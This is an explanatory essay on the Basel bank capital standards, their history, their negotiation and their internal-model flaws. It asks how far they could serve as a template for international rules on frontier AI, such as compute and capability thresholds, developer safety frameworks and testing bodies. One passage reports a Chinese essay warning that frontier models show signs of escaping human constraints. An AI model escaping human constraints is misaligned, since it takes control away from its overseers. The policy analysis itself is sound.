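# Lessons from banking standard-setting for international frontier AI safety rules

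## What are the Basel standards, and what would a counterpart for frontier AI regulate?

The Basel standards are international rules on how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, so that the owners bear the losses when loans go bad. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed the first version in 1988, replaced it in 2004, and overhauled the standards after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Almost every country with an internationally active bank has adopted some version, although the Committee cannot enforce them.

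That combination interests people who work on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of large companies build the most capable AI models and sell them across borders. A serious failure at one of these companies could hurt people in countries that had no say over it, and there is no world government to set the rules. Whether the banking method would work for AI depends on what it measures and requires, starting with capital.

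### Why a bank wants less capital than society does

A bank takes deposits, which customers may withdraw at any moment, and lends most of the money out for years. Capital is the part of its funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. A bank with 100 of loans might be funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of equity. If borrowers default on 5, the loans are worth 95 and the bank still owes depositors 92, so equity falls from 8 to 3 and depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on 10, the bank has only 90 to repay 92 of deposits, so the last depositors to withdraw lose money. In *Bank regulation and supervision*, Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), three members of the Basel Committee's staff, trace bank runs to this arithmetic, because depositors who suspect that the equity is gone have every reason to withdraw before others do.

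It is easy to picture capital as cash in a vault. In fact the bank lends it out along with the deposits, and the word only describes who loses first. Equity also needs nobody's decision to do its work. When a loan loses value, the shareholders' claim falls by the same amount at once, whatever caused the loss. (The rules also count some debt whose holders have agreed to stand behind depositors in the queue, but ordinary debt of this kind absorbs losses only after the bank has failed.)

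Shareholders would usually like to put in less equity, because that raises their return. Suppose the bank above earns a profit of 1 on its loans. On equity of 8, the return is 12.5%. On equity of 4, it is slightly under 25%, because the bank pays interest on the extra deposits. Depositors and other lenders could remove much of this advantage by demanding more interest from a bank with less equity. They mostly don't, because governments insure deposits and have rescued large banks, so somebody else bears part of the losses in a very bad year while shareholders keep the gains of a good one. Many tax systems also favor debt by letting a bank deduct interest, but not dividends, from its taxable profit.

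Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970. By one estimate they cite, the median crisis in a high-income country cost about 35% of a year's GDP in lost output over three years, and government support in the median crisis added more than 20% of GDP to public debt. In a formal model, Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis (2024), in *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, found that banks exposed to runs rely more heavily on deposits than a planner who weighs everyone's interests would.

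The size of the gap is unsettled. The studies that Esho and colleagues review put the best level of capital between about 10% and 20% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets, and the two ends of that range use different definitions of capital. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, warns that such estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions. The case for a minimum is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular number, and the number in the rules has always depended partly on judgement.

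A national minimum is not enough because banks operate across borders. In 1974 the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed after losses in currency trading, much of it done through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and the failure disrupted banks and markets abroad. Weak rules in one country can also harm others through competition, though less visibly. A country that lets its banks hold little capital lets them lend more cheaply and take business from foreign rivals, whose own supervisors then come under pressure to relax their rules. Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements (a bank owned by central banks, which hosts the Committee), calls financial stability a global public good for this reason and says failed cooperation would probably lead to a "race to the bottom".

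### A committee without legal power

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* page now lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the US Federal Reserve, the People's Bank of China, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of India. The Russian central bank is still listed but currently has no access to meetings. Every member is a public body. Banks comment on drafts but have no seat on the Committee.

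Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus, and their decisions have no legal force. Members do commit to putting the standards into their domestic rules by an agreed date and letting their peers check the result. According to the legal study *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, the charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality. Banks are legally bound only by the national rules that implement the standards.

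Basel I went from draft to law in about five years. The Basel Committee published proposals in December 1987, took comments from banks and supervisors, made some changes, and released the final text in July 1988 with the governors' endorsement. Each country then decided how to put the rules into law. In the United States, four agencies issued the necessary regulations in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, while some other countries needed legislation. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, and in September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's international banks met the minimum.

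The Committee's procedure is more formal today. It must invite written comments on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, and it usually publishes the replies. For major decisions it seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision. National authorities then write the rules, which may be stricter than the Basel text. Since 2012 the Committee has reviewed how faithfully these rules follow the standards. An agreed standard can stall at this domestic stage. In July 2025 Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* reported that European and British authorities had delayed parts of Basel III, citing American inaction.

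### From one ratio to 1,850 pages

Basel I rested on a single calculation. In the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), a document of 28 pages, the members sorted a bank's assets into a few classes and gave each a risk weight, the percentage by which the bank multiplies the asset to reflect its riskiness. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the requirement is

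$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}} \geq 8\%$$

At least half of the capital had to be equity and disclosed reserves. The four main weights were 0, 20, 50 and 100%, and national authorities could also use 10% for a few kinds of public debt. For a bank that holds 100 of each main class, the sums come out as follows. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
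|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Debt of OECD governments | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole bank | 400 | | 170 | 13.6 |

This bank's capital covers only 3.4% of what it owns, but it reports a capital ratio of 8% because the rule weights assets by risk. If the price of its government debt fell by 5%, the bank would lose 5, more than a third of its capital, on an asset for which the rule required no capital. The weights also did not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones within a class, so a loan to the safest company in the country and a loan to a failing one both required 8% capital.

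The Committee conceded that the weights involved "some broad-brush judgements", but still preferred them to a plain ratio of capital to total assets, for reasons that bear on AI. Weights allow fairer comparison between banking systems with different structures, make it easier to count promises such as guarantees that do not appear on the balance sheet, and do not penalise a bank for holding safe assets that it can sell quickly, such as treasury bills. A plain ratio requires as much capital for treasury bills as for speculative loans of the same value.

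The Committee published Basel II in 2004, after almost six years of preparation, to bring the weights closer to the real risks. It kept a table of weights, called the standardised approach, but let a bank use its own statistical estimate of its risk, called an internal model, if the bank's supervisor approved.

The Committee also arranged the framework in what it calls three pillars, which remain in place:

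- Minimum requirements are the ratios themselves, which by now cover losses from market movements and operational failures as well as from defaults.
- Supervisory review is the work of officials who examine a bank's risks as a whole, including those the formula leaves out, and who may demand more capital.
- Disclosure obliges banks to publish their risks and capital, so that investors and lenders can judge a bank for themselves and charge a risky one more.

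Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, which many banks had entered with too little equity and cash. The Basel Committee agreed the main parts in 2010 and finished in 2017. The new standard kept the 8% minimum capital requirement but required more of it to be common equity. It also added buffers: one for all banks, one that national authorities can raise during credit booms, and one for the largest banks. Finally, it required banks to hold liquid assets and introduced an output floor, which limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its capital requirement.

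The plain ratio also returned as a backstop. This leverage ratio divides capital by total exposure, without risk weights, and must be at least 3%. Esho and colleagues give the example of a Swiss mortgage of 100 francs with a risk weight of 30%. The weighted rule requires 2.4 francs of capital (30% of 100, times 8%) and the leverage ratio requires 3, so the bank needs 3. The leverage ratio therefore still limits a bank whose risk weights have drifted too low.

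The Basel standards have made banks stronger. Hernández de Cos reports that common equity at large international banks rose from under 10% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 14.3%, and from 3.5% to 6.1% of total assets. The increase relative to total assets is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the choice of risk weights. But the framework has also become long, at about 1,850 pages.

### What rules for frontier AI have to work with

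Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer trains one by running a vast calculation over text and other data, which gradually adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights (unrelated to risk weights), that determine the model's behaviour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that calculation. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

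Training compute is a convenient measure for legislators. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, try to break its safeguards and report serious incidents.

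Compute measures the resources used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do. A capability threshold is a tested level of dangerous ability above which stronger safeguards are required. Testers might check, for example, whether a model can guide someone without training through the production of a pathogen, or break into a well-defended computer network unaided. Such tests measure the risks that worry governments more directly than a count of operations does, but they are slower, more expensive and easier to dispute.

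The fullest sets of capability thresholds are currently in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which thresholds trigger which safeguards. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI also has one. A safety framework does for a developer roughly what the Basel minimum does for a bank, except that the developer can change its own framework, while a bank cannot change the 8% capital minimum. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause under certain conditions. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that a 2026 rewrite replaced these commitments with published roadmaps and risk reports.

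### Who has drawn the comparison, and how far it reaches

In January 2024 Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, told the *Financial Times* that the world was less likely to find the right answer to AI without a coordinated global response, and that it could to some extent draw on the experience of bank supervisors (reported in Prakash 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). His remarks were about cooperation, and he did not propose a ratio for AI or say what one would measure.

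A case study of the Basel standards, written to inform standards for AI and biosecurity, covers the history in more detail and is more cautious. It argues that there is little point in pushing for a Basel-like AI standard soon, before experts and governments agree on what the problem is, and predicts that such an effort would do worse than Basel did unless smaller accidents serve as a warning first. It adds that deliberate misuse of the technology by outsiders is a risk with no close parallel in bank capital rules.

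Mehta's paper, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most detailed attempt. It pairs six elements of bank regulation with AI counterparts and proposes scores for setting how strict the controls on a model should be. The proposal is a design with no experiments to support it. The table below draws on those six pairs and adds the other parts of the banking system described above.

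| In banking | Nearest counterpart in AI | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internationally active bank | Developer of frontier AI | Close |
| Capital | None | Mehta would require extra testing, audits and controls instead; these do not absorb losses |
| Risk weight | Training compute or tested capability | Disputed: compute is easy to count but indirect, capability is nearer the danger but hard to measure |
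| Internal model | A developer's own tests of its models | Partial: outsiders often have less access to the model than company staff do |
| 8% minimum | Safeguards required above a capability threshold | Partial: each developer mostly sets its own |
| Supervisory review | EU AI Office, UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Partial: all have technical staff, but the American centre cannot compel reports |
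| Disclosure | Published test results; documents and incident reports under the EU AI Act | Partial |
| Extra buffer for the largest banks | The EU's "systemic risk" category | Partial: it attaches to models, not to whole firms |
| Buffer that rises in credit booms | None | Mehta proposes controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Plan for winding up a failing bank | Plans to pause or shut down a model | Weak: largely voluntary |
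| Deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans | None | No authority can undo the harm once a dangerous model has spread |
| Basel Committee | None | No body writes AI standards that the United States, China and the EU have all committed to put into law |

Frontier AI has no counterpart to bank capital, which is the most important gap in the comparison. An accountant can check a bank's equity because it must equal assets minus liabilities, but no such identity links a model's training compute or test scores to the harm it might do. Mehta concedes this and adds that no market of creditors continually reprices a developer's risk, and that AI capabilities can shift within weeks or a few quarters, while credit cycles take years. Mehta also raises the strongest objection to the scheme, which is that ratios and buffers could make AI rules look rigorous and so give false assurance. Mehta replies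 that the scores are instruments to be calibrated in pilot projects. That is a fair answer for a research programme, but it means that nobody should base legal duties on the scores until the pilots have run.

A counterpart to Basel for frontier AI would therefore regulate precautions. It would set how thoroughly a developer must test a model, how well it must protect the model's weights from theft, who may use the model and with what tools, and how much of this an outsider must verify. These requirements would be proportional to some agreed measure of danger. A law could also require developers to hold insurance or equity against claims for damage, which would be literal capital. That might compensate the victims of a contained accident, but it would not recover a stolen model.

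Precautions also cover fewer risks than capital does. Eight francs of equity absorb eight francs of loss whether the cause is a property slump, a fraud or something no supervisor had imagined. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from breaking into computers, so regulators writing an AI standard would have to foresee the kinds of harm in a way that the Basel Committee did not have to when it wrote Basel I.

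## Why did rival governments agree on bank capital, and would they agree on AI?

The Basel Committee's capital standard came in 1988, fourteen years after the bank failure that led central bankers to found the committee. Governments feared another failure throughout that period, but for most of it they did very little about capital. The standard came only after American regulators had a domestic reason to want one and leverage over other countries.

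### From Herstatt to the 1988 standard

German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in the late afternoon of 26 June 1974. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day for currency trades. It was still morning in New York, where they were due to receive dollars in return, and the dollars never came. The losses fell on banks whose supervisors had no authority over Herstatt.

The new Committee first addressed who should supervise a bank that works in several countries. Its 1975 agreement, the Concordat, divided the job between the bank's home country and its hosts. A 1978 paper, which Esho and colleagues describe, added that supervisors should judge a banking group by its combined accounts. Suppose a parent bank has equity of 20 and puts 10 of it into a subsidiary. Adding the two banks' equity gives 30, but the group has only 20 to absorb losses. Combined accounts avoid this double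 counting, but they require a single definition of capital, and each country had its own. The Committee's later revision of the Concordat still contained no guidelines on capital ratios, according to the CIA's *International Banking Regulations*, an intelligence note from the period.

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and other Latin American governments followed. The largest American banks had lent these countries more than the banks' entire capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, many members saw the request as a rescue of the banks and demanded something in return. The resulting law, codified in the United States Code as *International Lending Supervision* (2016), required the banking agencies to set minimum capital levels. It also instructed the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury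 secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their own banks' capital.

American regulators proposed a risk-weighted rule in January 1986, and their banks protested that it would handicap them against foreign rivals. They mostly meant Japanese banks, which held far less capital and by then accounted for more than a third of international lending. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005) uses documents and interviews with officials to reconstruct what followed. Progress in the Basel Committee was slow, so the Americans bypassed it and partnered with the Bank of England. The Bank disliked a standard then emerging in the European Community, and London's banks faced the same Japanese competition.

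Each side counted some instruments as capital that the other rejected. They settled this by creating two classes of capital. Banks could count the undisputed class without limit and the disputed class only up to a ceiling. In January 1987 the two sides announced a joint standard and invited other countries to adopt it.

Japanese banks thought the proposal was an attempt to slow them down, but they also took it as a threat to shut them out of New York and London, and exclusion would have ruined their international business. They asked for one concession, which was to count unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. They owned large blocks of shares bought decades earlier and carried in their books at the old price. At the Committee's meeting in April 1987, most other members objected. The American and British delegates said share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any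 widening of the definition of capital.

The Japanese Ministry of Finance had a good argument, though. By the Anglo-American formula, Japan's banks were the weakest of the three countries' and Britain's the strongest. Yet the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to nine Japanese banks and to only one large American one, and it rated BankAmerica below investment grade. The ministry asked why a formula should contradict the market so completely, and in June the American delegation gave way in principle. (The market was wrong about at least one of the nine: the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan collapsed in 1998.)

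In September the three countries agreed to count 45% of the gains as capital, because tax would take roughly the rest if a bank sold the shares. Japan had wanted 70%. The 8% minimum came last. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, said it was set "by the seat of the pants", and it was roughly the ratio that well-capitalised banks already had. The July 1988 text differed little from the September agreement.

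### Four explanations

Political scientists disagree about why governments agreed on bank capital. Ethan Kapstein's *Governing the Global Economy* (1994) starts from the dilemma that bank regulators faced after 1982. If one country raised its capital requirements alone, its banks would have lost business. If all countries raised them together, they could have safer banks without that loss, so each had a reason to agree.

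Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that there were joint gains of this kind. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry with the banks, and to compensate the banks by shifting income to them from Japanese competitors. On this view, Japan agreed because the United States used its power over access to financial markets to rule out keeping the old arrangement.

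In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), Beth Simmons puts less weight on threats. In her account, a dominant financial centre chooses the rule that suits it, and other countries decide whether to adopt the rule. They adopt it readily if investors reward banks for meeting it, as Simmons thinks they did with capital. When adopting a rule brings no reward, as with rules against money laundering, the centre has to apply pressure.

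David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) traces international standards to the pressures regulators face at home. Legislators punish regulators for bank failures, and the industry punishes them for lost business. Usually some set of rules is tolerable to both. When a crisis coincides with foreign competition, no domestic rules satisfy both, so regulators seek an international agreement.

| Explanation | Who should start the talks | What investors should expect for Japanese banks |
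|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of contagion (Kapstein) | Countries whose banks face a common danger | No particular loss or gain |
| Costs shifted to rivals (Oatley and Nabors) | The country whose banks are losing business | A loss, with a gain for American banks |
| Pull of the financial centre (Simmons) | The dominant centre | A gain for banks that can meet the rule |
| Regulators under pressure (Singer) | Regulators facing both an angry legislature and foreign competition | No clear prediction |

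### What share prices showed

If the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones, Japanese bank shares should have fallen as the news came out. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, looked for this effect with an event study, which compares how a share moved around an announcement with how it would normally have moved. The study covered banks in seven countries (Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988.

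Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effects for shareholders in other banks were not statistically significant. Investors evidently did not believe the accord would take away the Japanese banks' advantage.

Event studies of this episode do not give very consistent results. A 1999 review of the evidence by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision includes an earlier paper by Cooper, Kolari and Wagster, which covered 12 announcements and 27 banks. It found that American, British and Canadian banks lost value, with American banks losing the most, and that the effect on Japanese banks was unclear. The two papers disagree about how much the accord hurt Western banks, but American banks did not gain at Japan's expense in either. Wilf, a political scientist then at Princeton, ran a similar test on Basel III and found that those rules did not help American banks either.

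Oatley and Nabors can reply that their claim concerns what American policymakers wanted, and that a plan to shift income may fail. That is fair, and the threat of exclusion was real enough to frighten Japanese bankers. But the United States did not dictate the terms. Japan negotiated because of the threat, and signed because the 45% concession gave it what it cared about most.

The trouble Japanese banks had in the early 1990s is poor evidence that the United States designed the accord to hurt them, though later events can make the accord look more damaging to Japan than it seemed at the time. The trouble came from a concession that Japan's own government had fought for, which let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. If a bank's shares had risen from 100 to 300, 90 of the 200 gain counted. If the price then fell by a third, to 200, only 45 counted, so this part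 of the bank's capital halved. Tokyo share prices fell by more than half after 1989. Salomon Brothers estimated in 1991 that the average capital ratio of the big Japanese city banks would be 8.39% with the Nikkei share index at 24,500 and 7.40% with it at 18,500. Japanese banks cut their international lending by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994.

Wagster's result does not rule out the other three explanations, so we have to use the negotiating record to distinguish between them. Simmons's explanation is hard to reconcile with the Moody's ratings, because investors in 1987 assumed that the ministry would let no bank fail and so did not punish Japanese banks for thin capital. Kapstein's dilemma was real, but it had existed since the 1970s and cannot by itself explain the timing. Singer's account explains the timing best, since the American agencies sought an agreement abroad within months of their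 banks' protests against the 1986 proposal.

This explanation also fits Japan, in a way, because a foreign standard gave the Ministry of Finance an argument it had lacked at home. Tamura shows that the ministry privately wanted its banks to hold more capital but had failed to make them do so. During the talks, it leaked selected warnings that the outcome might be severe, and the banks began raising money.

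### Why outsiders adopted the club's rules

Supervisors from twelve countries wrote Basel I for their own international banks. More than 100 jurisdictions have since adopted the Basel standards in some form.

The accord gave finance ministries outside the Basel Committee a free, very short rulebook that foreign lenders already knew. A bank from a small country that wanted to borrow dollars or open a branch in New York had to satisfy lenders and regulators who judged banks by the 8% minimum. Simmons's argument fits these countries much better than it fits Japan, because their banks had no top credit rating to point to. Like the Japanese ministry, some regulators also liked having an outside standard to cite against their own banks.

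Adoption was also easy because, before the Committee began its reviews in 2012, a country could announce the 8% ratio while counting doubtful assets as sound. The figure of 100 jurisdictions therefore shows how much governments wanted to claim to meet the standard, but it is much weaker evidence of how much capital their banks held.

### Who could bring whom to the table on AI

Developers in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so two governments could cover most of the field, whereas banking needed twelve. But having only two parties also creates a difficulty, because no majority can isolate one of them, as happened to Japan in April 1987.

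Kapstein's explanation requires governments to recognise the same danger. In 1982 an American bank examiner could look up exactly how much Mexico owed each bank, but no comparable record shows how much harm an AI model might do abroad, and governments disagree about whether the danger is serious. Some Chinese statements are surprisingly close to those of Western safety researchers. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Two months earlier, President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported, though he has since said that guardrails are acceptable if they do not leave the United States far behind China.

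The threat of exclusion worked in 1987 because Japanese banks were already earning money in New York and London. The United States has much less leverage of this kind over China in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for agreement on safety, but threatening to cut off access that China has already lost would have little effect. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, so a government cannot easily keep those models out of its market.

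The European Union is better placed to use access to its market as leverage, at least against American companies. Its AI Act applies to any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the European Commission can order it to withdraw a model. Few American developers would give up several hundred million rich customers. But the EU lacks a large frontier AI industry of its own, so it resembles a financial centre whose banks are mostly foreign.

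As of late 2026 the three governments' positions are far apart:

- The United States prefers voluntary commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December.
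- China wants an international body and is writing more rules at home. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In November 2026 the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported.
- The EU has binding law and wants others to follow it, but it has been loosening its own timetable. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported.

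Singer's theory helps explain this pattern. In 1986, the American agencies needed other countries to adopt capital rules because Congress had ordered the agencies to set a minimum, and American banks would not accept one unless their foreign competitors faced one too. No American agency is in that position on AI, because no federal statute requires one to set minimum safeguards for frontier models. The European Commission is closer to it, caught between a strict law and companies complaining about competitiveness. So far it has relieved the pressure by delaying part of the law. The American agencies had less room to delay because the statute required them to set a minimum.

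### Allies then, adversaries now

Almost all the countries that joined the United States in the 1988 bank capital agreement were its military allies, and Japan and West Germany hosted American troops. Japanese bankers suspected that the capital rule was really meant to slow them down, but when the Japanese finance ministry made concessions, it risked only some profits, not the country's security. The United States and China both regard leadership in AI as a source of military and economic power, and each has reason to suspect that a safety rule is really meant to slow it down.

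*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) answers part of this by proposing that governments agree on rules for civilian AI and leave out military uses, as they have long done in aviation and shipping. An international body would certify each country's regulation, and members would restrict trade with countries that fail. The AI Act similarly exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

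How easily civilian AI rules can be kept separate from military ones depends on the rule. A safety certificate for an airliner does not slow the design of a fighter jet, because they are different machines, but the same frontier model can serve both civilian and military uses. If a civilian rule delayed a model's training by six months, it would delay the army's version too, and neither government would treat that as a civilian matter. Rules that apply after training are easier to separate. A filter that stops members of the public from getting help with a pathogen does not hinder an army, and protecting the weights from thieves helps it.

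Rival governments can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the Cold War, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the treaties were legally binding and had elaborate means of verification, while the 2024 statement required neither side to give anything up. Under the Basel method, officials who trust each other agree on a text and go home to apply it. This is less binding than the treaties but more demanding than the statement, and it has little track record among adversaries.

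### Who would agree first, and on what

One agreement among allies is weak evidence for a forecast, but the order in which banking supervisors reached agreement is suggestive. They agreed first on who was responsible for a bank, then on how to compare banks, then on what counted as capital, and last on how much capital banks must hold. Governments would probably follow a similar order on AI. They could settle who tests a model sold in many countries, and whom a developer must tell about a serious incident, well before they could agree on a capability threshold.

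The banking record also suggests that a deal between two countries is more promising than a negotiation among many. The obvious pair is again the United States and the United Kingdom, whose government AI institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024. If the US government continues to oppose binding rules, the EU and the UK are more likely to start, by agreeing on shared tests and incident reports. American developers would then face foreign requirements and might ask their own government for a common rule, much as American banks did once they faced higher capital requirements at home.

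China would probably join later or by a separate route, and on narrow matters where neither side gains an advantage, such as keeping help with biological weapons away from terrorists. It would also want something in return. Japan joined the bank capital standard in exchange for an exception for the kind of capital its banks held, and within two years that exception became the weakest part of the standard. China would naturally ask for lighter treatment of models with published weights, which developers cannot recall after release.

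## What happened when banks measured their own risk?

Basel I applied the same risk weight to loans to all companies, which gave banks a reason to lend to weaker ones. Weaker companies paid higher interest rates, and because lending to them required no more capital than lending to safer companies, it could earn shareholders a higher return. Banks could also sell their safest loans to investors through securitisation and keep the rest.

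By the 1990s the largest banks were estimating the risk of individual loans for their own use, and they pressed the Basel Committee to let these estimates help set their capital requirements. In 1996 the Committee accepted banks' internal models for losses on traded securities. Basel II extended the idea to loans. The Committee wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely, and hoped that banks would manage risk better if their capital depended on measuring it well.

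The Committee wanted to keep the total amount of capital in the banking system roughly the same, so it multiplied the model-based figures by 1.06. From the start, this conflicted with its other aim of getting banks to adopt the new approach, which it encouraged by setting the formula to give them lower requirements than the standardised approach would.

Banks got only part of what they wanted. They could supply estimates about each borrower, but the Committee wrote the formula that converted those estimates into capital requirements, and it applied the same formula to every bank.

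### From a default probability to a capital requirement

The formula for a loan to a company has four inputs:

- The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened, after selling any collateral.
- The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would then owe.
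- The maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years.

In the simpler "foundation" version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the rules supply standard values for the LGD and the EAD. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates all three.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning. Some borrowers default every year, and a bank covers the average loss through the interest it charges and the money it sets aside. Capital is for the years when losses run far above average. The formula therefore estimates the loss in an extremely bad year and subtracts the average loss:

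$$K = \left[ LGD \times N\!\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \times LGD \right] \times \frac{1 + (M-2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}$$

K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan. N(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below x, and G is the inverse of N, converting a probability back to a value of x.

The large fraction comes from a simple model in which a company defaults when its assets become worth less than its debts. The value of those assets depends partly on the company's own luck and partly on the state of the economy, which affects every borrower at once. G(PD) measures how far the assets must fall before the company defaults. G(0.999), about 3.09, represents an economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. The whole N term is the share of such borrowers that would default in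 that economy.

R is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move with the economy. The Committee set it from supervisors' data, at close to 24% for the safest companies and 12% for the riskiest, because weak companies more often fail for reasons of their own. For a large company it is very nearly

$$R = 0.12 + 0.12\,e^{-50 \times PD}$$

The last part of the main formula is the maturity adjustment, where

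$$b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$$

The maturity adjustment raises the capital requirement for longer loans because the borrower has more time to deteriorate. The effect is stronger for good borrowers because their credit quality has more room to decline. Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 × K × EAD. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, so a bank that holds capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets holds exactly K × EAD.

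Two banks might assess the same loan of 100 to a large company, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. One might estimate the probability of default (PD) at 1% and the other at 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Share of such borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (45% of the row above, on a loan of 100) | 6.31 | 4.40 |
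| Average yearly loss, subtracted | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital required | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The table of illustrative weights that the Bank for International Settlements published in 2006 has the same results, 92.32% and 69.61%. (Both leave out the multiplier of 1.06, which Basel III later dropped.)

The second bank needs a quarter less capital for the same loan, and a supervisor would struggle to show that its estimate is wrong. Suppose a bank has 200 such borrowers and the true PD is 1%. On average two will default in a year, but there is a 40% chance that at most one will, and one default a year is the average for a PD of 0.5%. Recessions make a wrong estimate even harder to detect, because defaults cluster in them and are few in the years between.

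A bank can reduce its risk weights most by understating the probability that low-risk borrowers will default. Cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.5% lowers a borrower's risk weight by 23 percentage points, while cutting it from 5% to 4.5% lowers it by only about 5.

The Committee said it chose a confidence level as high as 99.9% partly because banks' estimates would contain errors. This margin works well against errors in both directions, but much less well if most of the errors lower banks' capital requirements.

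### The same German company, rated twice

To find out whether banks bias their risk estimates, a researcher needs to know what they would report if nothing depended on the estimates. The way Germany introduced Basel II happened to make this possible. From 2007, German banks moved to the new approach one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the probabilities of default (PDs) a bank reported therefore affected its capital requirements for some loans but not for others.

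*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the two groups using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use internal models, but they accounted for about half the loans.

The most telling comparison involves companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Those estimates were 22 to 29% lower than the other bank's. For a typical borrower, with a 0.38% chance of default, a gap of that size cuts the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

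The lower estimates were also wrong. In an earlier draft with yearly figures, Behn and colleagues report that the average estimated probability of default was 1.8% for loans under internal models and 2.6% for the others. But the loans under internal models defaulted slightly more often, at 2.1 to 3.0% a year against 1.9 to 2.6%. Banks also charged more interest on them, 8.9% on average against 7.7%, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew more about the risk than the models' estimates showed.

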